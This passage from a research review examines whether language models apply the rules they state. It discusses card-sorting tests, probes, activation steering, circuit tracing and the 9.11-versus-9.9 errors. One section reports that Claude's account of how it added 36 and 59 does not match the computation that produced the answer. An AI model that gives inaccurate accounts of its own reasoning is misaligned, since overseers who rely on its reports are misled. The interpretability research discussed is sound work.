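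The immediate answers also contain strong signs of perseveration. The averages imply that GPT-4o completed the first category in three of its ten text runs and never completed a second. A perseverative error means sorting by an old rule, so all 116 of its perseverative errors must have come from those three runs, about 39 in each. About 52 cards remained in each run after the first category, and a model that kept sorting them by the first rule would get about three-quarters wrong, which is also 39. Claude completed a category in five runs and then made about 32 perseverative errors in each. These runs resemble those of a patient with frontal lobe damage who finishes the colour category and continues to sort by colour.

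When Claude reasoned first, it made 6.3 perseverative errors per run, against 6.9 for people. Hao and colleagues count the first wrong sort after a rule change as perseverative, although nobody can avoid it. Claude completed five categories in every run, so about five of its 6.3 errors were unavoidable. A high proportion of perseverative errors can therefore mean that a model switches almost perfectly or that it never switches. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o made more perseverative than other errors over ten sessions and presents this as proficiency, but the total number of errors is needed to tell whether the model was switching well.

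Hao and colleagues also asked the models to act like people with impaired flexibility. The models produced similar deficits, which the researchers take as a hint that the models' cognitive architecture may resemble the brain's. This is weak evidence, because a model can imitate a deficit from a description without having anything like the damage that causes it.

### Newer models and a harder test

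*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers the newest models in these studies. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning switched on. The easy version of the card-sorting test has the usual three rules and a limit of 64 cards. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth rule and allows 96 cards. In both, the rule changes after only five correct sorts in a row.

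The score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards the model needed to complete it, and a rule the model doesn't complete scores 0. Eleven people averaged 0.782 across the versions of the test, or 0.838 when they could see their earlier answers, as the models could. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text cards. More models reached that range on card sorting than on the study's two other tests.

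These scores are not percentages of correct sorts. Someone who switches rules only after an error needs at least six cards for each rule after the first, so they can't score above 5/6, or 0.83, on those rules. People who could see their history averaged 0.859 on the easy text version. Some of them probably noticed that the rule changed after five correct answers and switched before making an error. A model could do the same, and its score would then partly reflect counting rather than adapting to feedback.

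Models did worse with pictures than with text, while people did almost equally well with both. In the weaker models' picture runs, most errors came after the model had found the right rule. The models either drifted away from it or returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded. Adding notes that restated the current guess at the rule and the latest feedback seemed to help on the hard picture version, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, some errors came from failing to keep track of the rule rather than failing to infer it.

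### Why the results conflict

Written reasoning has the clearest effect. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the same models more than doubled their text scores when they reasoned before answering. When they answered immediately, their results were close to those of the open models, so the two studies disagree much less than their titles suggest.

Reasoning did not reliably help the small models that de Langis and colleagues tested. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to reason scored between 14 and 30 per cent, while the ordinary version scored between 28 and 33. Qwen3-8B reached 53 per cent with one prompt but 22 per cent with another. They compared it with the older Qwen2-7B, so its gains may have come from improvements other than reasoning. The models often failed to finish reasoning within 30,000 tokens or described cards that weren't there. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote that sorting by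 count had been correct and then that the rule might have changed, contrary to the strategy in its prompt.

Pictures add another source of error, because a model may apply the right rule to a card it has misread. This probably explains part of the performance gap between text and picture cards, but not the poor immediate answers on text cards.

The form of the feedback may also matter. If the conversation contains only key-card numbers and "incorrect", the model has to compare the old card with the key cards again to work out which rule failed, but if it contains "colour" and "incorrect", the failed rule is already stated. The open models named their rule with two of the three prompts, yet Llama-3.1-70B did best with the third, which asked only for a number. That prompt also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether naming the rule helps.

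Newer models do better, but the 2026 study ran them with reasoning on, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, on 72 or 90 text cards. The rule changed every 12 or 15 cards, whether or not the model had found it. On a total score that combines card sorting with six other tests, seven models scored above 60 out of 100 and eight scored between 50 and 60. The card-sorting score counts only correct sorts, so it can't show whether a model kept using an old rule.

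Training on human behaviour does not seem to solve the problem. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments to simulate human participants. Li, Wang and colleagues found that it did no better than the original Llama on their benchmark. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave it a card-sorting test that was not part of its fine-tuning. Centaur made substantially more perseverative errors than people and abandoned the correct rule more often.

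### When the odds reverse

In a simpler test of switching, Namazova and colleagues had Centaur choose between two options that gave a reward 80 and 20 per cent of the time, then swapped the odds after 50 trials. In some runs Centaur kept choosing the first option until the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama adapted more as expected, although Centaur was better at predicting the next choice in a record of someone else's play.

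A rule can predict most of an adaptive player's choices without capturing how the player adapts. For example, "repeat the last choice" is right on most trials because the player usually does repeat, but it is wrong when the player switches. As in the digit example, the informative cases are those where two rules disagree, which here are the trials just after a change.

Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, tested whether models keep following a rule given in words after the evidence stops supporting it. Four models chose which of two opponents, Sam or Alex, to play at rock-paper-scissors. For 40 rounds, playing the weaker opponent gave a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance each of a tie and a loss. The odds then reversed for another 40 rounds. In half the conditions, the prompt described the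 initially weaker opponent with a sentence such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

All four models were slow to respond to the reversal when they had been given the sentence. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more flexible. Extended reasoning had limited and inconsistent effects, whereas it helped greatly in Hao and colleagues' card test.

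The models had plenty of evidence that the odds had changed. If the reversal exactly mirrored the original odds, the chance of losing to Sam rose from 15 to 70 per cent, which would make three losses in a row to Sam about 100 times more likely than before. But a model may also give weight to a statement in its prompt because the user made it. This could be sensible if the statement were about Sam's lasting ability and the losses were few, but it is harder to defend after 20 or 30 rounds.

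The experiment measured only GPT 5.2's choices, so it doesn't establish whether the model would still have named Sam as the weaker player if asked. If so, its stated and applied rules would both be out of date. If it would have named Alex but kept choosing Sam, it would be stating one rule and applying another.

### Asking for the rule on every card

None of these card-sorting studies compares the rule a model names with the card it then picks. Two of the prompts used by de Langis and colleagues asked for both the sorting principle and the choice, in the form "color - 2", but they report only how often the choices were correct and which kinds of error the models made. Anyone with the saved replies could check how often a model wrote "color" and then picked the key card that matched by shape.

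Their prompts asked which principle the model was using. A direct comparison with patients also requires the question "Which rule is correct now?", because a person may know that the rule is shape and admit to sorting by colour. On each trial, the researcher would give feedback on the last sort, ask for the current rule, and then show the next card and ask for a sort. Every card should match a different key card under each rule. After a change from colour to shape, the possible results would be:

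| Rule named as correct | How the model sorts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | By shape | Stated and applied |
| Shape | By colour | Stated but not applied |
| Colour | By shape | Applied but not stated |
| Colour | By colour | Old rule both stated and applied |
| Shape | By number, or on the pile that matches nothing | A slip, or no stable rule |

The researcher should judge each answer by the feedback available at the time. The first "incorrect" rules out colour but doesn't show whether the new rule is shape or number, so the model can reasonably name either. A model that names shape and then sorts by colour has still stated one rule and applied another.

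Researchers should vary whether the model names the rule before or after it sorts. A model that names the rule first may then sort to match it, and one that sorts first may name whatever rule fits its sort. Researchers can avoid both problems by copying the conversation after the feedback and asking for the rule in one copy and the sort in the other. This is impossible with patients, so comparing them with models would also require the two ordinary orders. Some runs should leave out the question about the rule, since asking it may improve the sorting.

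The test would also need models that learn a rule. GPT-4o's three stuck runs are a good starting point because the model had sorted ten cards correctly and then apparently kept using the same rule through dozens of "incorrect" replies. Running newer models with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning changes the rule they name, the way they sort, or both.

The pattern of errors would help to distinguish random slips from continued use of an old rule. Each card has three wrong piles, and only one of them matches the old rule. If a model names the right rule but sorts 12 cards wrongly, random slips should put about four of those cards on the old rule's pile. Ten or more would land there by chance in about one of every 1,800 sets of 12 errors.

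## What probes and interventions show inside the model

A model's answers can show which rule predicts them, but different computations can produce the same answers. To tell these computations apart, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, or to the model's written reasoning, made to see whether the output changes.

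### Reading information and changing it

In the earlier example, the model states "contains a digit" but labels strings as if they had to start with one. A researcher could record its activations on thousands of strings and train a probe to distinguish strings with a digit from strings without. The probe would very probably succeed, because the digit is in the prompt and the network has to represent the prompt somehow. A probe for "starts with a digit" would probably succeed too. Either result would show that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it to choose a label.

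An intervention can show whether the model uses the information. The researcher could find the direction in the activations that separates strings with a late digit from strings with none, and shift the activations along it. If the labels change, and a random shift of the same size doesn't change them, the direction affects the labels. If the labels don't change, the researcher learns much less, because the shift may have been too small or in the wrong layer, or the model may keep another copy of the information elsewhere.

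Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that probes can read information inside a model that does not determine the outcome. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems of two to four steps, and in some of them replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting which of the problems with planted errors would end in a wrong answer.

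This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers trained the probes to detect planted errors, not to predict final answers. A probe that gives nearly every faulty problem a high score can't distinguish the ones from which the model recovers. A probe trained on final answers might have done better. The models' own confidence scores were no more useful. When asked for one, the models almost always gave one of two extreme values, and they were wrong about equally often with either.

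### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method children learn at school.

The researchers then traced how the network had produced the 95 and found two parallel paths. One path works with rough sizes. Features (patterns of activity that seem to represent one concept each) for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works only with last digits, and its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

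The school method gets the tens digit from 3 + 5 and the carried 1, whereas the circuit gets it from the estimate, without carrying. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, the nearest number ending in 5. Choosing the nearest candidate simplifies how the features combine, but it shows why a rough estimate is enough.

An intervention supports the last-digit part of the account. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active when the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18. The first three digits stayed the same, which suggests that the last digit has its own path.

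Unlike the stated rule in the digit example, the school method predicts Claude's answer perfectly, so Claude's statement is wrong only as an account of how it reached the answer. Someone who could see only the answers would need to look at mistakes to tell which method Claude used. Forgetting to carry makes a sum ten too low, and can happen only when the ones digits add up to ten or more. A bad estimate could make any sum ten too high or ten too low.

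Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating human explanations, but learns to do them by whatever method training produces. This is plausible, but they traced the answer "95" and not the sentence about carrying the 1. They therefore identified components that produce the sum, not those that produce the explanation. Showing that the model states and applies the rule through separate pathways would require identifying both sets of components and measuring how far they overlap.

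Circuit tracing also has limits. The researchers train and trace a substitute network with 30 million features, which is easier to read than the original but only approximates it. They make up the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also take as given the original network's attention, which moves information between tokens, so the method doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular number. They group features and name the groups by hand, and remove the parts of the graph that contribute little.

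Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit behind a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each traced circuit as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. Some of these tests can't fail, because the technique holds the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that certain features change as predicted. They give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change from 1995 to 1998.

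### Hazards that a probe separates and the answers miss

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, applied probes to a medical task. Doctors had judged 144 of 400 messages about patients to contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the other 256 to be harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether each message needed action and what to do. Software then searched its replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 per cent). A probe on layer 23 of 28 separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

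AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the messages, while 45.1 per cent is the share of hazards caught with one particular way of deciding. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too low still ranks patients perfectly, so its AUROC for fever is 1, but a doctor using the normal threshold would miss every fever. The 45.1 per cent also leaves out false alarms, which affect AUROC.

The same data allow two fairer comparisons. The probe classified 96.25 per cent of the messages correctly, while the model's replies were right for 65 hazards and 216 harmless messages, or 70.25 per cent, a gap of 26 points. A model that called every message harmless would have scored 64 per cent, not much worse than the replies. The probe and the replies can also be compared by AUROC, which for a plain yes/no answer is the average of the share of hazards it catches and the share of harmless messages it clears. The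 replies' AUROC is about 65 per cent, 33 points below the probe's.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the software that scored the replies. The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example of a recommended action, but that phrase is missing from the printed list, which does include "call doctor" and "contact your provider". Messages about privacy also counted as hazards, though a sensible reply to one might contain no urgent phrase. When the researchers used a better list, the share of hazards caught rose from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent. They acknowledge this, but their headline figure still uses the original list.

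The probe had advantages too. Doctors wrote half of the messages for the study, and 66 per cent of those were hazards, compared with 6 per cent of the real messages in the other half. A probe that could only tell whether doctors had written a message would classify 80 per cent correctly, better than the model's replies, and would have an AUROC of 0.83.

But the probe must have done more than that. Its AUROC of 98.2 per cent means that it misranked only about 660 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazardous and a harmless message. Even if every misranked pair consisted of messages written for the study, the probe ranked at least 92 per cent of the pairs of such messages correctly. For the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same reasoning guarantees that it ranked only about 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

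The study provides good evidence that the activations contain enough information to separate hazardous messages from the rest, but weaker evidence that the model had reached a judgement of its own and then ignored it. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer examined, where the network has done little with the text, so much of what it detects may be the words of the message, such as the names of drugs and symptoms. The probe also learned what counts as a hazard from the doctors' labels, whereas the model had only a short instruction.

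### Trying to correct the answers

If the model had the right judgement but failed to act on it, strengthening that judgement inside the network should correct its mistakes. Basu and colleagues tried this in several ways. On Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into separate features, to raise the 20 features most associated with hazards. In another test, they calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, then added this difference to the activations while Qwen wrote its reply. They also tested Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down individually.

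| Change to the network | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features raised | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 22, strength 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
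| Difference added at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best setting for Steerling's hazard concepts was off, even though this should make a model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts worked about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model's replies in general. Almost all of the concepts were barely active to begin with.

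Raising the features in Qwen changed none of its replies, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But random features had no effect either, and a technical fault that kept the change from reaching the model would give the same result. Confirming that the next layer's activations had changed would rule this out.

Adding the difference at high strength was the only method that clearly corrected more cases than it made wrong. At strength 10, it corrected 24 per cent of the missed hazards. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the calculated direction corrected more cases than it made wrong, but a random direction did the opposite.

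Even this result may be too favourable, because the researchers calculated the difference from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless messages, where a push towards urgent advice would cause false alarms. A hospital would need to know how many false alarms to expect.

Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn what a model represents into correct answers. Their results support this for the methods they tested on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also propose using the probe separately to refer doubtful cases to a person. The model wouldn't have to use the information the probe detects, but the probe would first have to work on new real messages, where hazards are rare.

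### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which the right move is always known. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, received a text map of a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At every step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each step before reasoning.

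They wanted to know whether the model's moves made sense given what it represented about its position and what it seemed to prefer. Probes on the activations gave each possible state of the game (the agent's position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open) a probability *q*(*s*). The researchers call this the model's belief. They then fitted a value *g* to each state, so that the model's actual moves would tend to lead to states with higher values. The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by not choosing the best move under that belief:

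gap = max over moves *a*′ of E[*g*(state after *a*′)] − E[*g*(state after the chosen move)]

E is the average over the states, weighted by *q*(*s*). For example, suppose the agent is in cell A or cell B and the model moves right.

| Move | Value of the next state from A | Value of the next state from B | Average if A has probability 0.8 | Average if A has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
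| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a belief of 0.8 in cell A, moving up is worth 1.6 and moving right 1.0, so the gap is 0.6.

Over all 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the probes became worse at reading the state. On states not seen in training, they identified the exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. They were within one step of it 95.5 per cent of the time before and 60.8 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

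Part of the fall may instead come from the probe becoming less certain, because a vaguer belief makes the averages more alike and so shrinks the gap. In the invented case, if the probe gives A a probability of only 0.5, both moves are worth 1.0 and the gap is zero, although the model has made the same move with the same preferences. The researchers also calculated how much value the agent loses by not knowing its exact state. This loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the invented case as the belief becomes vaguer, and it rose from 0.214 to 0.314 in the real data. The sum of the gap and this loss fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and on the unseen states only from 0.700 to 0.670.

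The fitted values also describe the model's preferences poorly. They predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while a random choice among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. A large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the values fitted badly, not that the model acted against its own preferences. In a related experiment with a different map, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor on the best moves instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations evidently contained enough information to find the best route. But the best moves are also easier to predict because they follow one regular plan, while the model's moves include random variation.

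Three cases come closer to a mismatch between words and behaviour. In each, the model moved into a wall. When the researchers showed it the same map in a separate run and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. The model stated a fact about the map, not a rule, but anyone who knows that a wall blocks the way and wants to move should choose another direction. The question may also have drawn the model's attention to a cell it had overlooked when it moved. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present the cases as illustrations.

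On another 15 states, the model answered such questions correctly every time, while the probes were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. In the clinical study, the probe did better than the model's replies, so neither method is always better for finding out what a model represents.

### Changing the reasoning or the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what controls the move. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. When the researchers instead added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if its confidence in its eventual move was below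 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that confidence was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to at most the last twelve tokens of the reasoning, the model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases. Adding a random direction of the same size had the same success rate. Replacing the whole state of those tokens with the state from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent of cases. Yet a predictor could estimate quite well from the same activations how decided the model was.

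The comparison is uneven, because the transplanted text could replace hundreds of tokens of reasoning while the edits changed at most twelve. After an edit, the model could still read everything it had written earlier, which pointed to the original move. The researchers say their results show only that these edits don't reliably control the move, and that the model may still use the information.

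The transplants show that what gpt-oss-20b writes strongly influences what it does. In the bandit experiment, by contrast, Gemma wrote down infinite scores for the untried buttons but pressed one it had already tried. However, gpt-oss-20b often seems to settle on a move before stating one in its reasoning. Its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, typically some 500 tokens before it committed to that move in writing. So although the text influences the decision, not every sentence of the reasoning necessarily helped to produce it.

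### Learning a task from examples or from instructions

A prompt can specify a task with examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago") or with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). If both produced the same internal representation, a rule learned from examples would be in the same form as a rule given in words, and a model might be able to state it easily. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the representations are the same, using small Llama and OLMo models on 50 tasks.

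Researchers recorded the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the model did a task correctly from examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. They took the twenty heads that most increased the probability of the right answer and added up their average outputs to get a single vector, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a new prompt could make the model do the task. The researchers repeated the procedure with instructions instead of examples, using irrelevant text in place of the shuffled examples.

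In the best models, adding vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 on prompts that contained neither instructions nor examples. But the models relied mostly on different attention heads for instructions and for examples. Of the top twenty heads for each, seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and four in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the stronger intervention.

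The overlap is small but larger than chance would produce. These models have hundreds of heads, so two random lists of twenty would share fewer than one on average. The heads that the researchers found with instructions were also fairly useful for building vectors from examples, more so than the heads found with examples were for building vectors from instructions. Davidson and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as partly overlapping, which seems right.

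An instruction and a set of examples seem to put the network into different states, which may help explain why models that learn to classify from examples can't always state the rule. But the study measured only how well models perform tasks, not whether they can state the rules, and reading a rule in an instruction is different from producing one. To separate stating from applying, a researcher could add the vector from examples to a prompt that asks the model to name the task. If the model performed the task but named the wrong one, that would show that the vector carries enough information for the model to perform the task but not to describe it.

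### Representations that a model can put into words

People can describe a plan they are considering, but not how their brain adjusts their posture. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study that looks for a similar division inside a language model. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

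Researchers invented a method called the Jacobian lens to find what a model could say. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in a given layer's activations along which a small shift makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand varied prompts so that the direction reflects a general readiness to say the word and not a quirk of one context. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the space of such combinations the J-space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

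They then suppressed the J-space. The model could still speak fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had difficulty with more complex silent reasoning. This counts against a complete separation between stating and applying rules, because suppressing representations the researchers had selected for their connection with speech also damaged reasoning that the model never put into words.

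Rules that a model applies but can't state may operate in the automatic processing that survived. The rough estimate in Claude's addition may be one such rule. Nobody has shown this, since the addition study used a different model and method, but applying the lens while a model adds 36 and 59 would test it directly. The division is less helpful for explaining the opposite mismatch, where a model states a rule but doesn't apply it. Gemma had already written down its rule and its scores when it pressed the wrong button, so the error can't have come from an inability to put them into words.

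A training experiment links stating principles and acting on them more closely. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when no one interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honest" in those situations, and removing these representations undid most of the improvement. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' small Qwen model learned to state rules almost perfectly but predicted labels only at chance. The tasks are too different for a comparison to explain the contrast. A general disposition towards honesty can affect many kinds of behaviour, but a rule about three attributes helps only if the model checks those attributes in each new case.

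The researchers consider the lens approximate and incomplete. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary by two neuroscientists, who exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing.

The most important limit for research on rules is that the basic lens shows only concepts that fit in a single token. It could show "digit" whether a model uses "contains a digit" or "starts with a digit". GPT-3 made a similar mistake when stating a rule, naming the right word but describing its role wrongly. To learn which of the two rules a model represents, a researcher would still have to find the relation between the digit and its position, change it, and see whether the model's labels, its stated rule, or both change.

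## Whether the mismatches show separate pathways for knowledge and control

When a patient states one rule and sorts by another, it is natural to suppose that injury has spared the part of the brain that knows the rule and damaged the part that acts on it. Some researchers now make the same inference about language models. It has four steps:

1. The model states the right rule.
2. It applies a different rule to cases that the stated rule covers.
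3. Abilities that depend on the same machinery succeed or fail together.
4. Stating and applying therefore depend on different machinery.

The first two steps have good support in at least a few models. Gemma, for example, gave the untried buttons infinite scores and then pressed one it had already tried. But the argument also assumes that abilities that share machinery succeed or fail together, which is false of many ordinary systems. A weak car battery, for instance, can run the radio but fail to start the engine.

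The conclusion that knowledge and control are separate also has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense is that the model's activations differ when it states a rule and when it applies one. This is true of every model, because a network must have different activations when it writes "contains a digit" than when it writes "False". The strong sense is that the network has separate pathways, so that disturbing one set of components would change the rule the model states without changing the rule it applies, or the reverse. Only the strong sense would explain the mismatch.

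### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models explain procedures and carry them out through separate pathways. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o also called 9.11 the larger number. Yet both models could explain how to compare decimals, by lining up the points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with neurological patients.

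The example is weaker evidence for separate pathways than it looks. The correct difference is −0.79, and a pupil would get 0.21 by borrowing from the units column and forgetting to reduce that column by one. Claude's stated reason, that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, is true and means that 9.9 is larger. When Claude explained the method, it used these same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 > 9.11, so the rule did guide the answer when both were in the same text. Zhang quotes the wrong answers without counting how often the models gave them.

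Zhang offers three causes. First, a network learns one starting representation for each token from everything it has read, so the representation of "9.11" includes an association with the date of the 2001 attacks. Second, the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token after attention has gathered information from the others, cannot multiply exactly. Third, training a model to predict the next token treats an explanation of multiplication and a completed calculation as equally good text, so it doesn't teach the model to connect them.

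Only the last of these concerns separate pathways. The others would make a model bad at arithmetic regardless of how well it could explain arithmetic. The proof about multiplication doesn't apply to the opening example. It shows that a function made of straight pieces cannot equal *x* × *y* over an unlimited range, but the larger of two numbers is *x* + max(0, *y* − *x*), which is made of straight pieces.

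### Three kinds of sentence

To show the separation directly, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations, in three forms. For 56 × 76, one sentence explained the method, another gave the equation with its answer, 4256, and the third described a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, turned each sentence into a vector. In a two-dimensional plot of these vectors, the explanations formed separate clusters. The average vectors for the equations and stories were also closer to each other than to the average for the explanations.

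The separate clusters show that the network represents three kinds of text differently, which is unsurprising, since recipes and restaurant menus would probably form separate clusters too. The equations and stories may be close together because both contain the answer. The model also only read the text, so the distances can't show which components it uses to explain or calculate.

The evidence also comes from one old model, while the wrong answers came from two others. Zhang acknowledges that the plotting method may miss part of the structure. The distances between averages avoid that problem, but showing separate function requires an intervention, and neither measure involves one. The network could also use shared machinery even if the distances were large. If the shift from an explanation of addition to an explanation of multiplication pointed in the same direction as the shift from a sum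 to a product, the network would be using one code for the operation in both kinds of text, however far apart the averages were.

A second experiment counts against the claim. Zhang asked three models to multiply long numbers without a calculator, first directly and then with a prompt that set out every step.

| Model | 5 digits, direct answer | 5 digits, steps supplied | 10 digits, steps supplied |
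|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 20 of 20 right | 0 of 20 right |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 19 of 20 right | 0 of 20 right |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1 of 20 right | 0 of 21 right |

Claude's accuracy rose from about 10% to 100% (20 out of 20) when it had the instructions in front of it. Zhang regards this as a workaround for the disconnection. But if instructions can guide execution as soon as they are written down, the result supports only a much weaker claim, that a model does not automatically use a procedure it could have described. The same is true of people, most of whom need paper to multiply five-digit numbers.

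With ten-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini wrote perfect instructions when asked. Given Zhang's instructions, they got 95 to 100 per cent of the intermediate steps right but added them up wrongly every time. This is a mismatch between what they could state and finish, but the errors came almost entirely in one long addition, so they look more like the slips in the Tower of Hanoi than signs that the models were following a different rule.

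### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about when uneven performance across tasks shows that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice explained why a single dissociation, in which a patient fails at one task and succeeds at another, is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Both tasks may use the same component, but one may demand more of it. Moderate damage to that component can then impair the harder task and spare the easier one.

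Most reports of models that state a rule but don't apply it show only a single dissociation, and stating a rule is often the easier task. For example, it is easier to define a haiku than to write one. No one counted how many of Milner's patients named the rule and broke it, but such a count would also have shown only a single dissociation.

A double dissociation, like the one between the amnesic and Parkinson's patients, avoids this problem. Shallice insisted on comparing the patients with each other on each task, so that one does better than the other at stating rules, for example, and worse at applying them. Comparing each patient's own scores on the two tasks is not enough, because a severely injured patient and a mildly injured one could each do better on a different task even if both tasks relied on the same ability.

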